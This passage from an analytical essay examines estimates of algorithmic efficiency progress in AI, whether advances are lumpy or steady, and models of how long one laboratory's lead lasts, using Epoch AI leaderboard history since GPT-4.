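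capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

where *b* measures the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, give an average *k* of 0.168. Among the best models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the rise in *b* by *k* converts it into compute, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so efficiency grew about sixfold a year. The result is very sensitive to *k*. One Llama family alone gives 4 times a year and another gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

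The highest estimates are for a different quantity, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. They come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each capability level, it fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

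Two later studies give lower figures. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers multiplied efficiency by 7.5 between a period centred on early 2023 and one centred on late 2024, or by a factor of roughly 3.5 per year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models with the public recipes and training texts of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.57 per year.

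The last column of the table shows how many months ahead in methods a laboratory must be to make up for having half its rival's compute. It uses the earlier formula for converting a compute ratio into time.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Months of methods worth twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7 times | 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Best models on many benchmarks | 6 times | 5 |
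| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level | 16–60 times | 2–3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress on one benchmark | 3.5 times | 7 |
| Patel and Han | Small models | 1.6 times | 18 |

MIRI's figure is the least useful for a race at the frontier. A laboratory can reproduce an existing ability with little compute through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's output. This helps it catch up with the best large model but not surpass it. Fitting lines through a few models can also produce absurd results. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI, mentions that OpenAI's GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

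Ho also reports Parker Whitfill's criticism of Ho's own 2024 study, which assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If laboratories with better methods also use more compute, the estimate mixes the two effects, and the true growth rate may be as much as nine times lower. Ho's best guess, for all stages of training, is about tenfold growth a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times.

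The older estimates are still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) takes its range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, including the halving time of 8.4 months. All these figures are averages over time, and two laboratories with the same average could face very different risks of being overtaken.

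### How much comes from a few changes

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace the gains to particular changes. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes had improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Some overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over an older design predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

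Repeating the comparison at larger sizes gave a different result. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as the target loss became harder to reach. Extrapolating the curves to the compute of notable models in 2023 implies an advantage of 352 times.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total in logarithms |
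|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply. The better balance is the rule that Hoffmann and colleagues tested with Chinchilla.

These numbers rest on a long extrapolation. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale at which the 352-fold gain is supposed to apply. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the scaling exponents by 25 percent either way, but they concede that better tuning might improve the LSTM's curve. The 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study is 6.5 times their total, and better data and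 changes they did not include could account for the difference.

If gains depend on scale, one discovery can look like years of steady progress. Suppose a laboratory adopts a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token, and afterwards only buys more compute. Its efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Some of the yearly progress estimated in the first table may therefore come from an old discovery whose value increases with compute. A rival that knows the method and buys the same compute gets the same benefit.

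*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that laboratories may have found methods suited to large scale because they were expanding their compute. If their compute were fixed, they might look for other methods and make better use of small training runs. The fact that past gains came mostly from two changes would then be a poor guide to the future.

Improvements in training data are another reason to doubt that a few inventions explain most of the progress. In experiments by Patel and Han, better training text multiplied efficiency by 12 between 2019 and 2025, while better model recipes multiplied it by 3.7. The text improved mostly because researchers collected more of the web and filtered it more cleverly, which they can do step by step. But the experiments were small, and Patel and Han think careful filtering may matter less for large models. They also argue that new model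 designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that can't be measured in small experiments.

### When small advances average out

Suppose that *n* independent advances arrive at random each year on average. Measure each by the logarithm of its gain in efficiency, so that gains add up. Let *m* be the average size and *v* the relative spread of sizes, meaning their standard deviation divided by *m*. Average yearly progress is *nm*. Its variance is *n* times the average squared size, or *nm*²(1 + *v*²). Taking the square root and dividing by *nm* gives

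relative spread of yearly progress = √((1 + *v*²)/*n*)

With twenty equal advances a year, the spread is 22 percent, so good and bad years differ little. With one a year, it is 100 percent. If there are twenty a year but their sizes vary widely (*v* = 2), the spread is 50 percent, the same as with four equal advances. The spread is also larger when advances depend on one another, because twenty improvements that all depend on four discoveries are closer to four independent events than to twenty.

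In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that frontier companies frequently find algorithmic improvements of a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and once in a while 10 (quoted in Byrnes (2026), *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*). He guessed that together these gave a factor of about 4 a year. He did not say how often each size occurs, but five improvements of 1.2 a year, three of 2 a decade and one of 10 a decade would average a factor of about 3.9 a year.

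In this example, tenfold advances contribute 17 percent of average annual progress but 63 percent of its variance. The standard deviation of annual progress is 68 percent of the mean, even though more than five advances of all sizes occur in an average year. Efficiency typically triples in a year without a tenfold advance and grows about thirtyfold in a year with one. A laboratory that relied on five years of its own progress without a tenfold advance would badly underestimate how much a rival could gain in the sixth.

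Averaging works even less well if advances have no typical largest size. Suppose the chance that an advance is larger than *s* falls in proportion to *s*^(−*a*). If *a* is 2 or less, the variance of sizes is infinite, and the formula gives no finite spread for the yearly total. With *a* = 1.5, the total still becomes steadier as advances become more frequent, but halving its relative fluctuations takes eight times as many advances, compared with four times as many when the variance is finite. The history of AI contains far too few large advances to estimate *a*.

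Byrnes doubts Amodei's total. He thinks better learning algorithms have yielded less than a factor of ten since 2018, apart from the transformer and the later correction to the balance between model size and amount of training text. He suspects that companies count some gains twice. For example, if a company buys more chips and their utilisation drops from 60 to 40 percent, engineers who restore it to 60 percent achieve a 1.5-fold gain, but an outsider would see only that the company has more chips. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. He checks his view against a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 that cost about 600 times less than the original seven years later. He tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to data.

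Progress can be irregular at each laboratory even when the industry's trend is smooth. If ten laboratories each average two equal and independent advances a year, yearly progress at any one of them has a relative spread of 71 percent. The average over all ten depends on twenty advances, so its spread is only 22 percent. The race depends on the differences between laboratories, which this average removes. Suppose two laboratories each triple their efficiency in a typical year. If each averages two advances a year, the typical gap due to luck after one year is equivalent to a factor of 3 in compute. If each averages twenty smaller advances, the gap is only a factor of 1.4.

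The data from Mertens and colleagues show large differences within companies. After allowing for compute, date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, whereas shared progress raised efficiency 7.5 times. On difficult mathematics, the gap between percentiles was 186 times. But these figures overstate the role of luck, because companies deliberately tune some models for particular tasks and train others for general use. Differences in efficiency also matter most among smaller models. At the frontier, compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance, so an efficient small model is weak evidence that its developer could take the lead.

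### The transformer

The transformer was first developed to improve machine translation. An LSTM processes tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle and makes it hard to connect words that are far apart. In June 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, which let each token draw directly on all the others and processed them at the same time during training. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study that found it matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

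Estimates of how much the transformer improved the efficiency of language models vary widely. The 2024 study estimates a 7.2-fold gain, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 46. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, as above, 352-fold at 2023 levels. Nobody in 2017 had enough compute to observe the 352-fold gain, and at small scale an LSTM can be more efficient than a transformer.

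Google had published the transformer, so rivals did not have to rediscover it. OpenAI released its first transformer language model, GPT, in June 2018. Google's BERT followed in October 2018 and, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), set records on eleven tests of language understanding. BERT could not write a coherent paragraph, but OpenAI's design could, and OpenAI kept enlarging it. By the time of GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI arguably led in language models. The largest advance of the period did change which company led, but Google, which invented it, did not gain the most.

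### Teaching models to reason

OpenAI kept its next large advance secret for longer. In September 2024 it released o1-preview and o1-mini, models that reason at length before they answer. It had trained them with reinforcement learning, and it disclosed that results improved with more of this training and with longer reasoning. It did not publish the details of the training method, and it hid the models' full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from learning from it.

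Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed on the order of ten times as much compute for ordinary training to match o1 on science and mathematics tests. Part of this gain comes from using more compute on each answer, which offsets some of the saving in training.

Rivals caught up with o1 within months. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1-preview, with results close to o1's. Ho thinks this is less surprising if methods improve several times a year, especially if DeepSeek also used distillation. The full version of o1, from December 2024, scores 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of many benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025, scores 144.6, though the margins of error overlap.

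That was three and a half months after the full o1 and six and a half after the preview. OpenAI regained first place in April with o3, whose early results it had shown in December, so it was probably further ahead internally than the public record shows. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1's lead of just over three months was the longest on the index since GPT-4's, which lasted about a year.

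OpenAI's secrecy delayed its rivals, but they learned from the release of o1 that the approach worked. A laboratory that knows a problem has a solution can stop spending on other approaches, even if it has to work out the details itself.

### A breakthrough or a new input

Progress seems to have sped up around the time of o1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. It also cites a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration in three of four measures of capability, apparently driven by reasoning models.

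The date of the change is uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2025) also place it in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. When they tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for closer study.

If a breakthrough caused the acceleration, one would expect a jump followed by a return to the old pace. On the scale in the 2025 study, a single tenfold gain in efficiency is worth 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units, which is about 13 months of progress at the 0.35 units a year that the best models gained before the break. After the break they gained 0.69 units a year, so in 14 months the additional progress would exceed what a tenfold gain could explain. The faster trend has lasted longer than that. Epoch AI finds that the index has risen in a straight line since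 September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models.

Scaling a new input would explain this persistence better. Suppose reinforcement learning starts with 1 percent of training compute and reaches 50 percent two years later, while total compute grows fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold, or about 28 times a year. Once its share stops rising, it can grow only as fast as total compute. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, supports the same reading. It reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from later stages of training.

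The two explanations are compatible. Somebody first had to get this kind of training to work, but after that, laboratories could make further gains by adding compute. New methods and better training problems probably also contributed to the growth since 2024. The acceleration shows that a new method can start a long period of fast progress, but it is weaker evidence of lumpiness in the race than it first appears, because several laboratories took part in that progress within half a year.

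### What the disagreement is about

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether AI progress would depend on a few large advances or many small ones. Hanson argued that innovation in most fields comes mainly from many small advances that spread between competitors, and saw little reason for AI to be different. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could take one project far beyond all others, particularly if its system could then improve itself. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, a program with a fairly simple design that mastered Go without human examples, as evidence for his view. Hanson replied that success at one narrow task was little evidence about general intelligence.

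Later evidence gives some support to Yudkowsky on the size of discoveries and to Hanson on the size of leads. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a single design change accounts for most of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023, which is lumpier than Hanson's view would suggest. As Hanson would have expected, however, the transformer and reasoning both spread quickly, and neither gave one company a decisive lead.

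Other researchers disagree about how far current methods can go. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still argued in 2026 that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. His new company works on systems that learn to predict how the world behaves. Steady progress is more plausible on Amodei's view, since the improvements he describes mostly make existing methods cheaper.

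If Sutskever or LeCun is even partly right, more compute will keep improving performance on today's tasks, but it will be hard to predict when the next large advance will come and who will make it. A laboratory that is behind has good reason to try an unusual method, even one with a small chance of success, because copying the leader's method with less compute will probably keep it behind.

### Whether experiments make discovery predictable

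Laboratories find many improvements by testing ideas, and tests take compute. If each test independently has a 1 percent chance of success, 200 tests a year yield two improvements on average, with a standard deviation of about 70 percent of that average. With 2,000 tests, the average rises to 20 and the standard deviation falls to about 22 percent of it. A laboratory with a large budget for experiments could then forecast its algorithmic progress almost as well as the gains from a larger training run.

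This works best for improvements that researchers can recognise in small tests, such as better filters for training text. Other improvements show their value only at scale. Ho's review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. If a convincing test has to be ten times as large, ten times the compute allows no additional tests. The chance of success may also fall as researchers use up the obvious ideas.

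When an advance works only at large scale, its timing can be more predictable. Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time. If compute for experiments grows fourfold a year, a laboratory with half its rival's budget can run an experiment of any given size six months after its rival can. The larger laboratory gets the first chance to find such an advance, and the smaller one gets its chance soon afterwards, even if it has learned nothing from its rival.

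More compute helps less when a lab lacks the necessary idea. Google's researchers trained the largest model in their 2017 transformer paper in three and a half days on eight chips. Many of their competitors could have afforded the same experiment.

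## How long a lead lasts when both are at work

A laboratory may lead because it has more compute or because it has methods its rivals lack. How long the lead lasts depends on the size of its compute advantage relative to the gain from a typical advance in methods, and on how fast such advances spread.

### Compute and luck in one model

A simple model can combine the two. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe real laboratories. For laboratory *i*,

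log(effective compute) = *S* + *c*ᵢ + *u*ᵢ

where *S* is a trend that all laboratories share, *c*ᵢ is the laboratory's own advantage in compute, and *u*ᵢ is the combined size of the advances that only this laboratory has. After a fixed time, the spillover lag, each advance becomes available to everyone and moves from *u*ᵢ to *S*. *S* has no effect on who leads, because it cancels out like the common shock in Green and Stokey's model.

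Suppose laboratory A has twice as much compute as laboratory B, and the spillover lag is six months. Both make advances at random and equally often. If advances are large, each laboratory makes one every two years on average, and each advance triples efficiency. If advances are small, each laboratory makes five a year on average, and each advance multiplies efficiency by 1.116. Ten small advances, the average for two years, also triple efficiency, so average progress is the same in both cases.

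At any moment, a laboratory's exclusive advances are those it made in the previous six months. Their number follows a Poisson distribution, which describes how many random events occur in a fixed period. If the average number is *m*, the chance of exactly *n* events is e^(−*m*)*m*^*n*/*n*!. Here *m* is 0.25 for large advances and 2.5 for small ones.

With large advances, B is ahead whenever it has at least one more than A, because a threefold gain outweighs twice the compute. The chance that neither laboratory has an exclusive advance is e^(−0.25) × e^(−0.25), or 60.7 percent. The chance that each has one is 3.8 percent, and higher equal numbers add less than 0.1 percent. The counts are therefore equal 64.5 percent of the time. The two laboratories split the remaining 35.5 percent evenly, so B is ahead about 18 percent of the time.

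With small advances, B needs seven more than A to be ahead, because six more would multiply its efficiency by only 1.93. The difference between the two counts averages zero, with a variance of 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 and so a standard deviation of 2.2. A surplus of seven is therefore more than three standard deviations from the average. The exact probabilities add up to about a 0.2 percent chance that B is ahead.

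The size of the advances also affects how often B leads and for how long. With large advances, B takes the lead about once every two and a half years and keeps it for a little over five months on average. It usually loses the lead because its advance spreads, and sometimes because A makes its own advance before that happens. With small advances, B gets ahead once in 28 years and stays there for less than a month.

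| Spillover lag | B's time in front, large advances | Average length of B's lead, large advances | B's time in front, small advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 3 months | 0.01% |
| 6 months | 18% | 5 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 27% | 10 months | 2% |
| 24 months | 35% | 16 months | 7% |

A longer lag before advances spread helps B because both laboratories accumulate more exclusive advances while A's compute advantage stays the same. Secrecy therefore protects whichever laboratory made the latest big discovery, which may not be the one with the most compute. If some advances spread in weeks and others take a year, B's share of the time in the lead depends only on the average lag.

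A larger compute lead makes A much less likely to fall behind. With four times B's compute instead of twice, A would fall behind only if B had at least two more large advances than A, which happens 2 percent of the time. Extra rivals make A more likely to fall behind. If A faced three laboratories like B, at least one would be ahead of A about 43 percent of the time with large advances, but less than 1 percent of the time with small ones.

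The assumption that both laboratories make advances equally often probably favours B, since A has more compute for experiments. But even if A made large advances twice as often as B, B's share would fall only from 18 to 14 percent, because A's extra discoveries do little to protect it during the months when it has none that B lacks.

### How long advances stay exclusive

No public record shows when each laboratory learned each method, so the lag has to be estimated from indirect evidence. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The average lag since January 2026 was four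 months, slightly longer than the three months estimated in October 2025.

These figures measure how far capabilities lag, and a laboratory with less compute would trail even if it knew every method. Methods may therefore spread faster than the figures suggest. Distillation complicates the comparison because it lets a follower reproduce some of a model's abilities without learning how its developer achieved them. A lag of three to twelve months seems plausible for most advances. With that lag in the model, B leads 10 to 27 percent of the time if advances are large, and 2 percent or less if they are small.

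### Why the follower takes bigger risks

So far both laboratories have done the same kind of research, but a real laboratory can choose between reliable improvements and larger, less certain ones. Suppose B gives up small advances to look for threefold ones, which reduces its average progress by a fifth. It now makes one every two and a half years, while A continues with small advances. With a six-month lag, the share of time B leads rises from 0.2 percent to 14 percent, even though the typical gap in effective compute widens slightly, from 2 times to 2.1 times.

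An old intuition from sport is that the losing side has nothing to lose by taking risks. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) formalises this in a model of a race with no final period. It gives conditions under which the leader chooses the steadier of two technologies and the follower chooses the riskier one.

An earlier paper, *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), explains why the two firms see risk differently. In its model, both firms have the same fixed research budget and choose only which of two approaches to pursue. A leader already earning close to the maximum has little to gain from extending its lead and much to lose from being caught, so it wants the gap to change as little as possible. A follower that is far behind wants the gap to change because it can hardly do worse.

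For example, suppose one approach has a 50 percent chance of moving a firm forward a step in each period, and the other has a 45 percent chance. If both firms take the better approach, they succeed or fail together and the gap never changes. If only the follower takes the other approach, it gains a step with probability 0.45 × 0.5 = 22.5 percent and loses a step with probability 0.5 × 0.55 = 27.5 percent. The gap widens on average, but the follower now has a chance to catch up.

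The leader would prefer to copy the follower's choice, as the leading boat does in a two-boat sailing race. But in Cabral's model the firms choose at the same time, so neither knows what the other will do, and both choose partly at random. When one approach is slightly better, the leader chooses it more often than the follower does, so a large lead grows on average. Unlike in Vickers's patent auctions, the lead grows even though both firms spend the same amount and their combined profit is constant.

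The result has limits. If one approach is much better than the other, both firms take it. With more than two competitors, the leader can't copy all of them at once, and Cabral suspects the best strategy becomes much more complicated. He also conjectures that the leader would increase its advantage further if it saw the follower's choice before making its own. A trailing AI laboratory that announces an unusual approach may therefore lose much of the benefit, particularly if the leader has enough compute to try the same approach alongside its own.

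*Go for broke or play it safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) models two firms that each choose how much their progress varies but not how fast they advance on average. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both take risks while the gap is small, so one firm soon gets well ahead of the other. Among AI laboratories, the same choices might produce a clear leader less often, because a lead in methods shrinks as the methods spread.

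Risky research can also keep a follower from giving up. In *Hail Mary Pass*, named after a desperate long throw in American football, Liu (2023) models two firms that each pay a running cost and can advance steadily or take a gamble. Only the firm in front can win, with a constant hazard rate *λ*. The follower gambles however poor the average return, until it falls too far behind and quits. If the gamble has the same average return as steady work, solving Liu's equations gives the largest gap at which the follower stays:

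largest gap = *σ*/√(2(*r* + *λ*)) × arcosh[(*φ* + √(*φ*² + 8))/4]

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of a year's progress from the gamble, *r* is the interest rate, *φ* is *λ* times the prize, divided by the yearly cost, and arcosh is the inverse hyperbolic cosine. With *r* at 5 percent, *λ* at 0.45 and *φ* at 4, the largest gap is about 1.4 times *σ*. The follower therefore stays until it is almost nine months behind if *σ* equals six months of steady work, but quits before it is two months behind if *σ* equals five weeks.

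As *σ* approaches zero, the largest gap at which a follower stays in the race also approaches zero, so any lead ends the race, as in the steady races of Fudenberg and colleagues. Lumpiness can therefore keep competitors in a race even when it rarely puts them in front. In Liu's model, the leader also gambles when the gamble has a somewhat better average return than steady work and the follower is close to quitting, because a little luck would then drive the follower out.

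Evidence from people who compete for large prizes fits only part of this theory. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero observed both what professional competitors attempted and what they achieved. Those just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further down took less. If laboratories behave similarly, long shots are most likely to come from those that could take the lead with a single success. But a laboratory's research programme involves many people and investors, so individual competitors are only a loose guide.

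### When better models speed up research

A gap can also widen without luck. Laboratories use their own models to write code and run experiments, so the one with the best model may improve its methods faster.

The combined model can include this feedback. Let *G* be A's lead over B in effective compute, measured in doublings, and let *G*₀ be the part that comes from extra chips. Suppose that each doubling of the lead makes A's research faster than B's by a fraction *f*. If B's own research doubles efficiency *d* times a year, A gains an extra *fdG* doublings a year, and each extra gain stays exclusive for *L* years. The lead then settles where

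*G* = *G*₀ + *fdLG*, or *G* = *G*₀/(1 − *fdL*)

If A has twice as much compute as B, *G*₀ is 1. In the earlier example, each laboratory's own research multiplies efficiency by about 1.73 a year, so *d* is 0.79. With a six-month lag, A's lead in effective compute rises from 2 times to 2.1 times if *f* is 10 percent, and to 3.2 times if *f* is 100 percent. If *f* is 100 percent and the lag is one year, A would have 28 times as much effective compute as B.

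If *fdL* reaches 1, the lead grows without limit, because A makes new gains faster than its old ones spread. A stable gap could start to widen this way even if *f* and *L* stay constant. When AI speeds up research at every laboratory, *d* rises, so a six-month lag covers more progress than before.

Nobody knows *f* well. In a note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists, two METR researchers (2026) describe the effect of more capable models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link in the feedback. They list reasons an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data and of compute for training or experiments. AI systems might also improve at research without improving as much at other work. The researchers don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid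 acceleration. They call their numerical estimates very loose and a first draft.

Laboratories publish measures of how much they use AI, which are easier to collect than measures of research speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a change from staff copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to agents writing and editing whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and code output per person has risen eightfold.

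Neither figure means that research is eight times as fast. Suppose researchers spent a quarter of their time writing code, and agents now do 80 percent of that work without needing their attention. The researchers save 20 percent of their time, so they work 1.25 times as fast. The gain would be larger if agents also chose experiments well, and smaller if researchers had to spend much of the saved time checking code.

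Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using the model for some weeks before anyone outside could buy it. But the chart measures only spending, and discoveries may not have increased in proportion.

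How long a lead lasts also depends on which kind of discovery AI speeds up. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several observers think that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, an agent could make a laboratory's small advances much faster but have little effect on how often it makes a large one. This feedback would strengthen the leader without making it much safer from a rival's breakthrough.

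METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times as fast, or about 4 percent faster per improvement. People spent roughly 16 hours for each 1 percent gain, mostly on ideas that failed, though METR stresses that this estimate is very uncertain. Six AI models, each with a budget of up to $10,000, tried to beat the March 2026 record. Agents had made only small contributions by that date. This is evidence against a large *f* in early 2026, but people had already found many of the easier gains on this task, and later models may do better.

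### Who has led since 2023

Epoch AI lists the models that have held first place on its capabilities index since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and 17 models have led since, for a median of about seven weeks each. A company keeps its lead when it replaces its own best model, so The Decoder's report that the lead changed hands 17 times overstates how often one company overtook another. Between April and October 2025, for example, OpenAI took first place four times in a row, with o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro.

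First place passed from one laboratory to another eight times up to June 2026. The table shows how long each lead lasted and how many index points separated the new leader's model from the previous leader's, both calculated from Epoch AI's dates and scores.

| Laboratory in front | From | Days in front | Margin on taking the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | 1.0 |
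| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | 0.7 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 | 6.6 |
| Google | March 2025 | 22 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | 2.2 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180, to 9 June 2026 | 1.3 |

The count would be ten if it included 5 February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released the slightly higher-scoring GPT-5.3 Codex. Either way, OpenAI led about 80 percent of the time from February 2024 to June 2026, so the lead was much more stable than one would think from the seven-week figure. Its rivals took the lead four times and kept it for six weeks on average.

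GPT-4's long lead may have come more from compute than from a breakthrough. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about five times its speculative estimate for Claude 2, which Anthropic released four months later. If compute grows fivefold a year, the earlier formula converts this advantage into a lead of about a year. The lead would be shorter if rivals' methods also improved during that time, so the match with the actual 352 days is partly luck.

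Later models show that the most training compute does not always produce the highest score. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, used an estimated 18 times as much training compute as GPT-4. It scored 137.6, well below the 142.7 of o1, a model trained to reason that OpenAI had released two months earlier. Because OpenAI made both models, differences in staff or access to chips cannot easily explain the result.

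### Errors, release dates and hidden models

Many of the lead changes in the table are uncertain because the margins are small. Epoch AI counts a model as the new leader if its estimated score is higher by any amount, and in all eight changes the confidence intervals of the old and new leaders overlap. The two models could still differ, especially if some of the error affects both scores in the same way. But seven of the eight margins were 3 points or less, which is under three months of progress at the index's pace of 14 points a year since September 2024.

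Past rankings can also change, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores when it adds models and tests. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, giving Anthropic its first lead since 2024. In Epoch AI's later table, the recalculated scores put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points.

An index with other tests may also rank close rivals differently. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. It keeps some of its test material secret to make it harder for laboratories to tune their models to its index. A customer who needs a particular ability could reasonably prefer a model that leads on neither index.

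Release dates alone can make the lead change hands. Suppose laboratories A and B are equally advanced and improve at the same steady rate, and each releases a model every four months, two months after the other's release. Each new model beats the rival's two-month-old one, so the lead changes hands six times a year without any luck or breakthrough. Even if A's research is one month ahead, B's new models still beat A's latest release, and each laboratory leads half the time. A would lead without interruption only if its research were more than two months ahead.

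This explains how a model can typically stay on top for seven weeks while the laboratories' underlying positions hardly change. It also means a company can stay in front longer by releasing more often. OpenAI led for 216 days from April 2025 through four releases, each with a smaller margin than the one that began its lead in September 2024.

Public scores also leave out models that laboratories have not released. If o3 were dated from OpenAI's first results in December 2024, Google would not have taken the lead in March. First place would then have changed hands six times instead of eight, and OpenAI would have led continuously for more than fourteen months. That dating is unfair to Google, though, because it counts OpenAI's internal progress but not Google's. Epoch AI's table also lists an early preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos without a score, so that model could not rank first however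 capable it was.

### What the pattern says about lumpiness

Only one lead change in the record looks like a breakthrough. In September 2024, o1-mini beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.6 points, more than twice the next largest margin, and OpenAI then stayed in front for six and a half months. The date fits the arrival of reasoning models. One such event in just over three years shows that large advances occur, but it is not enough to estimate how often.

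The other changes could come from small advances, release dates, errors in measurement, or large advances that spread quickly. In the combined model, B leads about 10 percent of the time whether the laboratories make threefold advances that spread in three months or small advances that stay secret for two and a half years. B's lead also lasts about three months on average in both cases. Someone who saw only how often the lead changed hands and how long it lasted could hardly tell the two cases apart.

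B's lead is larger if it is one large advance ahead of A than if it is seven small ones ahead, but the difference is probably too small to distinguish the two cases on Epoch AI's index. B has 1.5 times A's effective compute in the first case and 1.08 times in the second. By Ho and colleagues' estimate of how much compute raises capability, those leads are worth about 1.4 points and 0.3 points on the index, where the confidence interval for a recent model is more than ten points wide.

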